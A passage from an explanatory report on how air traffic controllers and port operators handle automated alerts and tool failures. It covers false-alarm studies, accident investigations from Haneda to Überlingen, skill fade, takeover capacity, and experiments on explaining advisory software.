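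Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested more directly for a cry-wolf effect. They analysed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts in US en route centres to determine which alerts were true and how controllers responded. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent. If false alerts make controllers less responsive, controllers in the centres with the most false alerts should have ignored more true alerts or reacted to them later.

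Controllers in centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers responded later. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on almost the same number of alerts, also found no link between a centre's false-alarm rate and losses of separation. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert, as in the FAA study. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the FAA did not need to change the alert software substantially.

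The figures of 45 percent and more than 80 percent differ largely because the studies defined false alerts differently. Wickens and colleagues counted alerts as false if no conflict existed, while Allendoerfer and colleagues also counted correct alerts about conflicts that the controller was already dealing with. These correct alerts are distracting, but they give a controller little reason to think the software is wrong.

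The 2009 study is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect in ordinary en route work, but weaker evidence about the rare cases that lead to accidents. It compared only five centres, and even the worst had a far lower share of false alarms than the 91 percent in the arithmetic example. Controllers also often knew about the conflict before the alert, so the study may have included few cases in which they didn't. A cry-wolf effect would do the most harm in those cases.

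In one study, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less when a conflict was hard to visualise. In this research, relying on an alarm usually means assuming that all is well while it is silent, and complying means acting when it sounds. Controllers may therefore have been less willing to act on alerts about these conflicts, perhaps because the alerts looked false when the danger wasn't obvious.

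### What happened in the accidents

Investigators' reports give more detail about individual failures, although a handful of accidents can't show how often such failures happen. The table also includes a near miss in New York, where the warning worked.

| Event | Warning | Response | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haneda, Tokyo, 2024 | Silent colour change on tower displays | No controller recalled seeing it | Intercom calls and a congested taxiway |
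| Washington National, 2025 | Audible conflict alert | Controller asked the helicopter crew about the jet | One controller handling helicopters and airliners |
| Helge Ingstad, Norway, 2018 | No effective alarm ashore | VTS operator had lost track of the frigate | Frigate not broadcasting its position |
| LaGuardia, New York, 2026 | No alert in the tower | Controller radioed "stop" | Overlapping radio calls |
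| JFK, New York, 2023 (near miss) | Sound and visual alert | Controller cancelled the take-off | Another aircraft crossing the runway |

#### Haneda: 67 seconds of yellow

On 2 January 2024, a controller at Tokyo's Haneda airport told a Coast Guard aircraft to taxi to a holding point beside the runway and added that it was first in line for take-off. The captain understood this as permission to enter the runway. The aircraft crossed the holding line at 17:46:13 and stopped on the runway, where a landing Japan Airlines A350 hit it at 17:47:27. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died, and all 379 people on the airliner escaped.

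The warning system was working, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024). From 17:46:20, 67 seconds before the collision, it turned the runway yellow on the tower's displays and changed the colour of the two aircraft's labels, but it made no sound. A similar system at Chitose, another Japanese airport, had included a three-stage sound alarm since 2013.

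If the radio call and the start of a climb would have taken a little over 20 seconds, as Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate, the controller had about 45 seconds to notice the warning and decide what to do. But other tasks took up that time. At 17:46:11, a colleague in the radar unit had interrupted by intercom to ask for closer spacing between arriving aircraft. The controller checked the departures on the airport surface display, refused, and told the tower's coordinator.

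The controller then noticed that an aircraft had stopped behind another on a taxiway. Six months earlier, one airliner's wingtip had struck another's tail at Haneda, so the controller considered moving the front aircraft forward and watched the colleague responsible for the one behind. Both were sensible, but they drew the controller's attention away from the runway.

A second colleague in the radar unit saw on a display that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway. At 17:47:12 this colleague, expecting the A350 to abandon its landing, asked the tower what was happening to it. The tower controller didn't understand the question, because it didn't mention the runway and the A350 was approaching normally. Only 15 seconds remained, so even a clear warning may have come too late.

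All three tower controllers whose views the report gives had a low opinion of the system. It often warned them when nothing was wrong, partly because its designers had added safety margins to the aircraft's measured positions. It could also warn about normal, safe procedures. The coordinator "normally did not expect to take any action" even after seeing a warning. The tower had no rules for responding to warnings, no formal training on the system, and no written explanation of what triggered the warnings.

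The controllers said they didn't recall seeing this warning, so there is no evidence that anyone saw and dismissed it. Years of false warnings may have taught them not to look at the yellow display, or they may have missed a silent warning from a system they trusted. The accident fits both explanations. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the board's second progress report again noted the lack of training and formal procedures.

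Japan has since strengthened the runway alerts at its eight major airports, according to a Japanese paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

In a near miss at New York's JFK airport in 2023, an American Airlines 777 crossed a runway without permission while a Delta 737 was accelerating along it. The tower's surface alert system gave a sound and visual warning, and the controller cancelled the Delta aircraft's take-off clearance five seconds later, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The sound probably helped, since people can hear an alarm while looking elsewhere. But the JFK controller may also have been less busy or had more confidence in the system than the Haneda controller, so comparing the two incidents doesn't isolate the effect of sound.

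#### Washington: an alert that was easy to discount

In the Washington collision of January 2025, the controller reacted to the danger. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the controller radioed the military helicopter's crew about 20 seconds before impact to ask whether they could see the passenger jet, and a conflict alert is audible in the background of that call. The controller then told them to pass behind the jet. The crew may not have heard the words "pass behind the" because someone in the helicopter was pressing the transmit button at that moment.

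About two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's crew said they could see the jet and received permission to keep clear of it by eye. Controllers call this visual separation, and it lets aircraft pass much closer together than radar separation does. In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues listed it as a common source of unnecessary alerts, because the software can't detect when controllers are using it. The alert in Washington was correct, but it would have sounded much like one for a helicopter whose crew was safely watching the right aircraft.

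In its final findings, from January 2026, the NTSB mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path and the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation. It also cited the tower team's high workload, since one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and the lack of safety alerts to the two crews. A safety alert is a formal warning that a controller must give to pilots in imminent danger. A question about whether they can see the other aircraft is much less urgent, so the pilots never got the full urgency of the warning the controller had received.

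#### LaGuardia and Helge Ingstad: no warning to miss

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck crossing the runway, and both pilots died. The tower had cleared the truck to cross. AVweb's *NTSB: LaGuardia Surface Alert System Did Not Trigger* reports that the tower's surface alert system produced no alert because it couldn't track several closely spaced vehicles with enough confidence. The truck also had no transponder to broadcast its position. Soon after the accident, the NTSB's chair said it was too early to tell whether an alert could have prevented the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

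The people in the truck got two correct warnings. The controller called "stop, stop, stop", but a firefighter who heard this didn't know who it was for, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. Lights at the runway entrance, which signal crossing traffic to stop, stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. But the lights contradicted the controller's permission to cross, and a warning is easier to dismiss when someone in authority has just said the opposite.

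The frigate Helge Ingstad reported to Norway's Fedje VTS centre before entering its area early on 8 November 2018, but it wasn't broadcasting its position through AIS. Norway's accident investigators found that the VTS operator had not kept track of the frigate. When the pilot of the tanker Sola TS asked which ship was approaching, the operator at first couldn't say. The frigate's bridge crew mistook the tanker's lights for a fixed object near the shore.

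The investigators also concluded that the centre's automatic plotting, warning and alarm functions were not well enough suited to its work. The operator therefore had to remember the frigate with little help from the software. Both this accident and LaGuardia show that an alarm can stay silent either because the traffic is safe or because the system hasn't recognised a vessel or vehicle. Neither accident is evidence that operators ignore alarms.

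### What carries over to learned models

All of these were conventional alerts, based on fixed rules about positions, speeds and times, so the accidents don't show how well learned models would work or how people would respond to them. But the base-rate arithmetic applies to any alarm, because it depends only on how rare conflicts are and how often the alarm is right. Staff would also need to hear or see the warning and know what to do.

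A learned model might produce fewer false alarms than a fixed rule if it predicts aircraft paths better. But its mistakes would be harder to anticipate, and they could change when developers retrain the model. Controllers might then find it harder to tell which alarms are false.

### How controllers learn when to trust a tool

Controllers get a lot of practice at telling real alerts from false ones. For an ethnographic study (one that observes people at their normal work) in *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) visited two UK operations rooms and interviewed 12 controllers, as well as instructors at a training college. One controller recalled a tool that displayed many potential conflicts whenever an aircraft was due to climb. At least half were not real, and controllers had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts".

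Another controller considered a tool "spot on" 90 percent of the time and had learned from being "caught out" to be cautious in the remaining situations. Procter and Rouncefield describe such knowledge as a map of where a tool deserves more or less trust. Controllers build it from their own experience and from colleagues on the same watch, the team that shares their shifts. Watches sometimes use the same tool in different ways, so a controller who changes teams may pick up different habits.

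Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers decide whether to believe a tool's output. Controllers learn the unusual situations in which the tool tends to be wrong, and use what they know about how it works. When in doubt, they compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

This is close to calibrated trust, but the studies don't measure how often the controllers' judgements are correct. Controllers who dismiss false alerts may also dismiss a true one. If half of 1,000 alerts are real and a controller judges 99 percent of them correctly, the controller will still dismiss five real conflicts. Controllers at Haneda had also learned from experience how much to trust their warning system. Their low opinion of it was understandable, but it didn't help them on the evening when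 the warning was correct.

Comparing tools works best if they use different information. UK conflict detection tools use the instructions controllers give. If a controller tells a pilot to climb to one level but enters another, every tool that uses the entry will have the same error. Their agreement may then look like independent confirmation. To find the error, the controller would have to check the aircraft's actual climb on radar or ask the pilot.

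## Can people take over when the system fails?

When a tool stops working altogether, someone has to do its job by hand, which can be difficult. People who have been supervising traffic usually know less about it than people who have been controlling it, and they may also be out of practice. If the tool has raised capacity, there may be more traffic than anyone can handle without it.

### What supervisors know about the traffic

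Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, tested how much controllers know about traffic they only watch. Sixteen controllers each worked four half-hour scenarios in an FAA simulator. In two they controlled the aircraft as usual, and in the other two they watched a recording of traffic that an expert had controlled. One scenario of each kind was busy. The researchers asked questions by telephone, much as controllers in a neighbouring sector might, and timed the answers.

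Controllers watching busy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the current situation as they did in the other three scenarios. Their answers about what would happen next were no slower. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions after watching traffic than after controlling it. Yet when watching, they rated their awareness about as highly as when controlling, and found the work easier. This is worrying because supervisors who feel well informed have little reason to look more closely or ask for help.

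The experiment didn't include a failure, so it can't show how well these controllers would have taken over. The delays were also only seconds long. An experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, published in 2001, comes closer to measuring the harm. Fewer than 20 certified controllers handled simulated traffic in two ways, keeping the aircraft apart themselves or monitoring while pilots did so.

According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of the experiment, the controllers noticed potential conflicts in heavy traffic almost two minutes later when monitoring than when actively controlling. In moderate traffic, monitoring caused no delay. Controllers missed 65 percent of the potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 percent in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between monitoring and active control. The aircraft flew freely chosen routes,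 which the controllers weren't used to, so the delay might shrink with practice.

A controller who would normally notice a conflict four minutes ahead would have two minutes left after such a delay. That is usually enough to resolve one conflict, because the radio call and the start of a climb take little more than 20 seconds, but it may not be enough if the tool has failed and several pairs of aircraft need attention.

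Supervisors also have to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of management by exception, in which a controller leaves the traffic alone until something goes wrong. A controller who steps in early may interrupt a plan that would have worked, while one who waits for clear evidence has less time to solve a harder problem.

Some exceptions leave almost no time to decide. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a prototype assistant for remote towers that carries out routine tasks unless the controller vetoes them. The controller is expected to intervene if, for example, a landing aircraft fails to leave the runway. The same paper says that a sudden event can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. If controllers react similarly, they could lose much of the available time.

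According to the National Research Council, the safety of any takeover depends on the margin between the time available and the time people need. It warns that typical response times can overstate this margin. Suppose half of controllers can recover within 40 seconds, but one in 20 needs 100 seconds. If 60 seconds are available, the median controller has 20 seconds to spare, while the slow one recovers 40 seconds too late. Experiments may also underestimate response times because participants know that a failure could occur.

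### Ships and cranes operated from shore

There is much less evidence on takeovers in ports than in air traffic control. Researchers have run some simulator experiments with remotely supervised ships, but no one seems to have published comparable delays and error rates for crane operators. The results from air traffic control may not apply to ports, because a failed crane can usually stop safely while an aircraft has to keep flying.

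A ship is somewhere in between. At 12 knots it covers 370 metres a minute, so during a two-minute delay like the one in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment it would travel 740 metres, nearly twice the length of a large container ship. The supervisor might still be able to stop the engine or drop anchor, but neither would help much in a narrow channel with another ship close behind.

Remote crane operators may also get more practice at taking over. At many automated terminals, the crane moves a container through the yard automatically and a person guides it the last few metres onto a truck. An operator who does this several times an hour is unlikely to forget how. But one operator may serve several cranes. If the automation fails on all five of an operator's cranes, the operator can run only one at a time, so capacity falls by 80 percent.

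The one-operator-per-crane rule in the US East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract limits this problem for new yard cranes. The union wanted the rule to protect jobs, but it also keeps people available who can run the cranes by hand.

### Do unused skills fade?

Researchers have expected automation to erode controllers' skills for decades. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) traces the idea to a 1951 study of air traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people become more important as control systems become more advanced, because they are left with the harder cases.

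It is plausible that controllers' manual skills fade when they rely on automation, but there seems to be no published study that follows working controllers for months or years and measures how their skills change. In one simulation, participants who were better at detecting conflicts by hand responded faster and more accurately when the automation failed. This suggests that manual skill matters in a takeover, though much of the difference between participants had other causes. The simulation doesn't show how quickly the skill fades.

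Most of the direct evidence comes from pilots. In 2014, NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and working out what to do next. If controllers are similar, they could have trouble taking over, because nearly all their work is mental. But controllers would lose different skills from pilots, and perhaps at a different rate.

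### Should supervising an agent count as practice?

UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their validation, which allows them to work a particular sector. Procter and Rouncefield cite this rule when discussing agents that might one day control a sector under supervision. They suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on work so that controllers don't lose their skills.

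The UK's 14-hour requirement is low. US controllers handle traffic for about four hours per shift, and at that rate a controller would meet it in three and a half shifts. A controller working 16 such shifts a month could leave the traffic to an agent nearly four fifths of the time and still get 14 hours of manual practice.

If hours spent supervising an agent also counted toward keeping a validation, a controller could keep it without giving a single instruction. Supervising may help a controller remember the sector's routes and usual problems, but it gives no practice in planning a solution and carrying it out by radio. An agent that only makes recommendations is a harder case, because the controller still talks to the pilots but may never have to find a solution alone.

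The cautious choice would be to exclude hours spent supervising the tool until someone shows that supervision preserves the ability to control traffic unaided. Even then, the number of hours is a crude measure, because 14 quiet hours at night exercise different skills from 14 busy ones. Regulators could ask for some of the practice to take place in heavy traffic, or in a simulator with the tool switched off.

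The National Research Council also recommends designing systems so that recovery doesn't depend on skills that are likely to fade. For example, a simple procedure for stopping new traffic would be easier to remember than how to resolve six conflicts at once.

### Fifteen aircraft in a sector for twelve

Even a well-practised controller may be unable to take over if the tool has let in too much traffic. The average number of aircraft in a sector is

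*N* = *λT*

where *λ* is the number entering per hour and *T* is the time each one spends there, in hours. Suppose aircraft take 18 minutes, or 0.3 hours, to cross a sector. If 40 enter each hour, 12 are present on average. Suppose also that 12 is the most a controller can handle unaided, and that a new tool allows managers to raise the flow to 50 an hour. There are now 15 aircraft in the sector.

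If the tool fails, there are three too many. Aircraft leave at 50 an hour, so if no more enter, the excess clears in 3/50 of an hour, or 3.6 minutes. During that time the sector is over its limit, and the controller may still be catching up on what the tool was doing. For an unaided limit of *L* aircraft, the time over the limit is

*T* − *L*/*λ*

This assumes that new arrivals stop at once, but aircraft can't stop in mid-air. If neighbouring controllers need five minutes to turn aircraft away or put them in holding patterns, the sector stays at 15 aircraft for those five minutes and is over its limit for 8.6 minutes in total. The neighbours also need room for the extra aircraft, and they may have none if the same tool has failed for them too.

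Taking over becomes harder as automation increases capacity. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared manual, interactive and fully automated conflict resolution at one, two and three times current traffic. It found significant safety benefits from automation, which supports using it while it works. In the example, though, three times the traffic would mean 36 aircraft in the sector, and even if arrivals stopped immediately, it would take 12 minutes for the number of aircraft to fall to 12.

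A real limit is less abrupt than this. A controller can probably cope with a thirteenth aircraft for a minute, and a colleague may be able to help. Managers can also use only part of the added capacity. At 45 aircraft an hour, the controller handles an average of 13.5 at once, and the excess clears in two minutes. If managers leave the flow at 40, the tool adds no capacity but makes the controller's work easier, and a failure leaves no excess to clear.

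Higher capacity also makes it harder to keep skills fresh. If a sector can take 50 aircraft an hour with the tool and 40 without it, each hour of manual practice reduces capacity by ten aircraft. For one controller practising 14 hours a month, the reduction is 140 aircraft a month. Practising in quiet periods would avoid this reduction, but would prepare controllers poorly for a failure at a busy time.

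### What happened in five real failures

None of the failures in the table began with a learned model. They are still useful evidence, because AI tools depend on similar networks and data, and the people who take over face similar work.

| Event | Work done by hand | Capacity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | Matching aircraft to flight plans and watching for conflicts | No reduction in traffic | 22 minutes, until the collision |
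| UK flight plans, 2023 | Entering flight data | About 60 plans an hour instead of 700 to 800 | Flight limits for 7 hours |
| Maersk, 2017 | Taking bookings and labelling containers | About 80 percent of company volume | About 10 days |
| Felixstowe, 2018 | Sorting out problems with a new system | No published figure | Months |
| Nagoya, 2023 | Little or no truck handling | Near zero for trucks | About two and a half days |

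#### Überlingen: traffic continued without the usual safeguards

On the night of 1 July 2002, technicians at the Zurich control centre were changing how its systems divided up the airspace. At 21:13 UTC they began switching the controllers' workstations to a fallback mode. The radar still worked, but the system no longer matched new aircraft to their flight plans automatically, and the visual conflict warning was off. About ten minutes later, the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres also went out of service.

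One of the two controllers had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was handling all the traffic, with an assistant who wasn't qualified to control aircraft. The controller remembered that fallback mode raised the minimum separation from 5 to 7 miles, and tried to match an aircraft to its flight plan by hand.

Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance to Friedrichshafen airport, so the controller had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies. The controller tried to telephone the airport but couldn't get through. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, someone had programmed the backup telephone system incorrectly.

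Meanwhile, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. The neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert 128 seconds before the collision, and its controllers tried eleven times to call Zurich. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The collision avoidance systems on the aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

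Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the visual warning, which was unavailable in fallback mode, would have drawn the controller's attention in time to prevent the loss of separation. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it. The investigators also blamed poorly coordinated international rules on collision avoidance systems, so the fallback mode was only part of the cause.

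Like most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed, the controller didn't fully know which functions the fallback mode removed. The written notice said that controllers would have to work in this mode, but didn't explain what that meant. The BFU considered that the centre could have worked safely without the missing functions if it had compensated for them, and that at least one more controller should have been working. Instead, the centre accepted traffic as usual during maintenance that was due to last about six hours.

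#### The UK: flights stopped but aircraft stayed apart

On the morning of 28 August 2023, one flight plan caused the software that prepares flight data for UK controllers to shut down. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and its route included two places with the code DVL: Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software mistook one for the other, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid passing on bad data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

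Controllers still had flight data for the next four hours, but it would become less accurate as routes and speeds changed. Staff at seven terminals could enter changes to a total of about 60 plans an hour. They concentrated on aircraft already in the air, while NATS and EUROCONTROL held others on the ground.

The first limit, at 11:00, was 360 flights an hour for the whole UK. It fell to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and led to 1,600 cancelled flights, according to The Independent.

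The review panel considered whether more people could have done the work by hand. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80 percent of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months of the year, at an annual cost of £10.75 million. The failure probably cost £75 million to £100 million. Even if the extra staff prevented that entire loss, hiring them would pay for itself only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected them to make more errors, and the panel agreed that hiring on this scale wasn't justified.

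Faster repairs look more promising. An engineer on call at home took an hour and a half to reach the site and restart the system, but the restart didn't fix the fault. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. NATS had based engineers' rosters mainly on planned maintenance, so the Civil Aviation Authority's panel recommended matching them to how busy air traffic is.

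#### Maersk, Felixstowe and Nagoya: finding the containers

Ports can usually stop work more safely than air traffic control centres can, but they may find it harder to continue by hand. A controller who loses flight data can still see the aircraft on radar and talk to the pilots. A terminal that loses its records has thousands of similar-looking containers in stacks, and nobody knows where each one is or which ship it is for.

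On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Staff took bookings through WhatsApp and private email accounts, kept records in spreadsheets, and taped paper documents to containers. The company rebuilt its network in about ten days, reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volume had fallen by only 20 percent and that staff had handled the rest manually.

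That figure doesn't show that a terminal can work at 80 percent of its capacity without computers. The attack hit 17 of the 76 terminals run by Maersk's port business. If the terminals had all been the same size, and those 17 had stopped completely while the rest worked normally, the total would still have been 78 percent of normal. Some of the affected terminals did stop for days, including highly automated ones that had few people or machines suited to manual work.

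Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, replaced its terminal operating system in June 2018. The new system was running, but faults and unfamiliar procedures slowed the work. Hauliers struggled to get appointments, and shipping lines sent some ships to other ports. The disruption lasted for months, although the staff knew the port well. Planners' experience with the old software was less useful, and they had to learn new screens and procedures while containers kept arriving.

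In July 2023, ransomware disabled the system shared by the container terminals at Nagoya, one of Japan's largest ports. The terminals stopped accepting and releasing containers by truck for about two and a half days, until engineers restored the system. The Japanese government estimated that the attack affected 37 ships and about 20,000 containers. There seems to be no published figure for how much work on ships continued by hand.

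Terminals may prefer to wait for a repair because a full count of the yard takes so much work. If a yard holds 20,000 containers and each takes a minute to find and record, the count takes roughly 333 hours of work, or an eight-hour shift for about 42 people. Containers at the bottom of a stack may take longer, and the count is useful only if nothing moves in the meantime. If the terminal saved a copy of the yard plan every hour on a computer outside the network, staff would only need to check the containers that had moved since the last copy.

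## Can better design help people judge the advice?

Most tests of better designs with controllers have measured how often people accept the advice. Unless some of the advice is wrong, acceptance rates don't show whether people are judging it well. A good design helps people accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice, rather than just persuading them to accept more of both.

Suppose software tells a navigator to turn left or right in 32 encounters, and four of these recommendations are wrong. A navigator who accepts 71 percent of all advice, right or wrong, and otherwise turns the other way will choose correctly about 21 times. If a new display raises acceptance to 90 percent for right and wrong advice alike, the navigator will choose correctly nearly 26 times. But the navigator is no better at spotting errors and now follows an average of 3.6 of the four wrong recommendations,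 up from 2.8.

Designers have tried six main remedies, which ask different things of the person.

| Remedy | What the person has to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommendation | Check the reasons | Plausible reasons can make wrong advice more convincing |
| Show the software's confidence | Decide how much is enough | The software can be confident and wrong |
| Offer several options | Compare them | All the options may contain the same error |
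| Match the person's own style | Check a familiar solution | The software may copy the person's mistakes |
| Criticise the person's proposal | Find a solution and respond to criticism | The criticism takes time and may be wrong |
| Show the limits of safe action | Find a solution within them | The limits depend on the forecast |

### Explaining the recommendation

The 32 encounters come from a real experiment that included wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 psychology students steer a simulated ship online. The software gave each direction penalties for passing too close to the other ship, straying from the original course and departing from the collision regulations, then recommended the direction with the lower total. The students then had eight seconds to choose a turn. The researchers had told them beforehand what the criteria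 were and that the software was reliable but not perfect.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, students followed only 71 percent of the advice, although 87 percent of it was right. They accepted 89 percent of recommendations to turn right but only 63 percent of those to turn left. Turning left usually meant passing in front of the other ship, against the rules they had learned. The ships passed much closer together when students rejected the advice. In the new experiment, students followed the advice more often and kept their ships further apart.

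Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation, but they compared the students with those in the earlier experiment, which used an older version of the software. That version ignored the collision regulations, so the new advice probably looked more sensible to students even without an explanation. Students who follow software that is right seven times out of eight will also do better on average, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

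Woroch and colleagues' experiment more directly supports explaining a tool in advance, because learning when the tool was likely to be wrong helped busy volunteers. They could learn this before the work began, whereas an explanation shown with each recommendation takes time when the person is already busy.

Explanations given during a task have had mixed results elsewhere. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises earlier research, in which explanations usually helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. But some studies found no benefit, or found that explanations made people too inclined to agree with the advice.

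#### Why this manoeuvre and not another?

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried to keep explanations short by comparing the recommended manoeuvre with an alternative. Their software gives each possible manoeuvre *m* a total cost

*C*(*m*) = *f*₁(*m*) + *f*₂(*m*) + … + *fₙ*(*m*)

where each *fₖ* measures one objective, such as avoiding a collision or keeping to the planned speed. The software recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest total, *m*\*. To explain why it prefers *m*\* to an alternative *m*′, it finds the objective with the largest value of

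*fₖ*(*m*′) − *fₖ*(*m*\*)

and puts that advantage into words, for example by comparing how far from the other ship each manoeuvre would pass.

Four experienced marine officers each reviewed four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. Their responses suggest that the comparisons helped them understand the software's objectives. The explanations were especially useful in encounters with several ships, but they could add to the officers' workload. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing the explanations on request or only in certain situations.

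However, the formula selects only arguments in favour of the recommendation. Suppose the recommended turn scores 2 for collision risk and 5 for straying from the route, while the alternative scores 6 and 2. The system prefers the recommended turn because its total is lower (7 against 8), but the explanation mentions only its lower collision risk, not its longer detour. An officer would need to see both to judge whether the choice was sensible.

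The simulation also assumed that the software had the exact positions of the other vessels, so the officers never had to spot advice based on a wrong position. If the software placed a tanker 300 metres from its true position, the explanation would also give the wrong passing distance.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested several layers of additional information on a ship's display. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the layers didn't improve every aspect of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

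#### Explanations that reveal a fault

An explanation can also give people good reason to agree less with the advice. Controllers watched the Hawk agent direct simulated traffic while a display showed which other aircraft Hawk treated as relevant to each decision. Procter and colleagues found that this let the controllers trace Hawk's excessive caution to an aircraft that was only slowly catching up with another. However, the controllers were only observing and had time to comment.

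Developers may need more detailed explanations than controllers do. The Mallard agent's developers built a replay that shows each conflict, how Mallard classified it, which solution Mallard chose and how the plan changed. An instructor can use the replay after an exercise to check whether solving one conflict created another. Kent and colleagues consider this detail essential for testing but think it would burden controllers during routine work.

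### Showing how confident the software is

In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half the participants the software's confidence in each recommendation. This did not improve their decisions. In general, participants followed the advice less often on harder problems, where the software made more mistakes and they trusted it less. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found, in a task with uninhabited vehicles, that explanations helped people use advice correctly but confidence information didn't.

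A confidence figure can help only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. If the software reports about 90 percent confidence for right and wrong recommendations alike, the figure doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Even if the figure is accurate, a controller who sees "80 percent" still has to find out whether this recommendation is one of the four in five that are right.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which warnings to show. The European SafeOPS project studied software that predicts when an aircraft will abandon its landing and go around. In CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, the SafeOPS coordinator reports that tower controllers would accept the software missing some go-arounds if the predictions they saw carried 90 percent confidence. If the confidence figure were accurate, one warning in ten would be false, whereas 85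 percent of the Conflict Alert warnings in Tang's recordings were false.

The controllers gave this view in workshops, so it doesn't show how they would respond at work. Also, if the software can predict only four go-arounds in ten with enough confidence to meet the threshold, the other six will come without a warning. Controllers would have to remember that an aircraft may still go around even when the software gives no warning.

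### Advice that matches the controller's own style

Controllers may reject good advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Westin (2017) tested this in *Strategic Conformance* with 16 participants from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, most of whom were working en route controllers. They first resolved conflicts by themselves in 16 two-minute scenarios. These were four scenarios, each shown in four orientations, with the entry and exit points renamed so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

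About three weeks later, the participants returned and received what they believed was automated advice. Half of it replayed their own earlier solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict in a different but safe way, for example by turning the other aircraft. Participants had 15 seconds to respond.

| Advice | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Participant's own earlier solution | 75.0% |
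| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% |

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Participants also responded faster to their own solutions and agreed with them more. They accepted 74.6 percent of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quieter ones, so traffic had about as large an effect as the match did. They may have needed the help more when busy, or had less time to object.

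The participants still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions (61 out of 256, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*). To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Some controllers were inconsistent. In four versions of the same conflict, three of the 14 turned one aircraft behind the other twice and in front of it twice. A controller might therefore reject their own earlier solution because a different one now seems better.

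The follow-up only weakly supports the benefit of matching. Trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching recommendations and 12 of 18 others. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, whether the researchers attributed the advice to a person or a machine. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, which is understandable because the researchers had told everyone that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way.

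Neither experiment included wrong advice, so they show what makes controllers accept a safe recommendation but not whether controllers would notice a dangerous one. Matching could make dangerous advice harder to notice. If a controller tends to leave too little room behind a fast aircraft, software trained on that controller's decisions may recommend the same spacing, and the controller will probably find the advice natural. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

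### MAHALO: three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation

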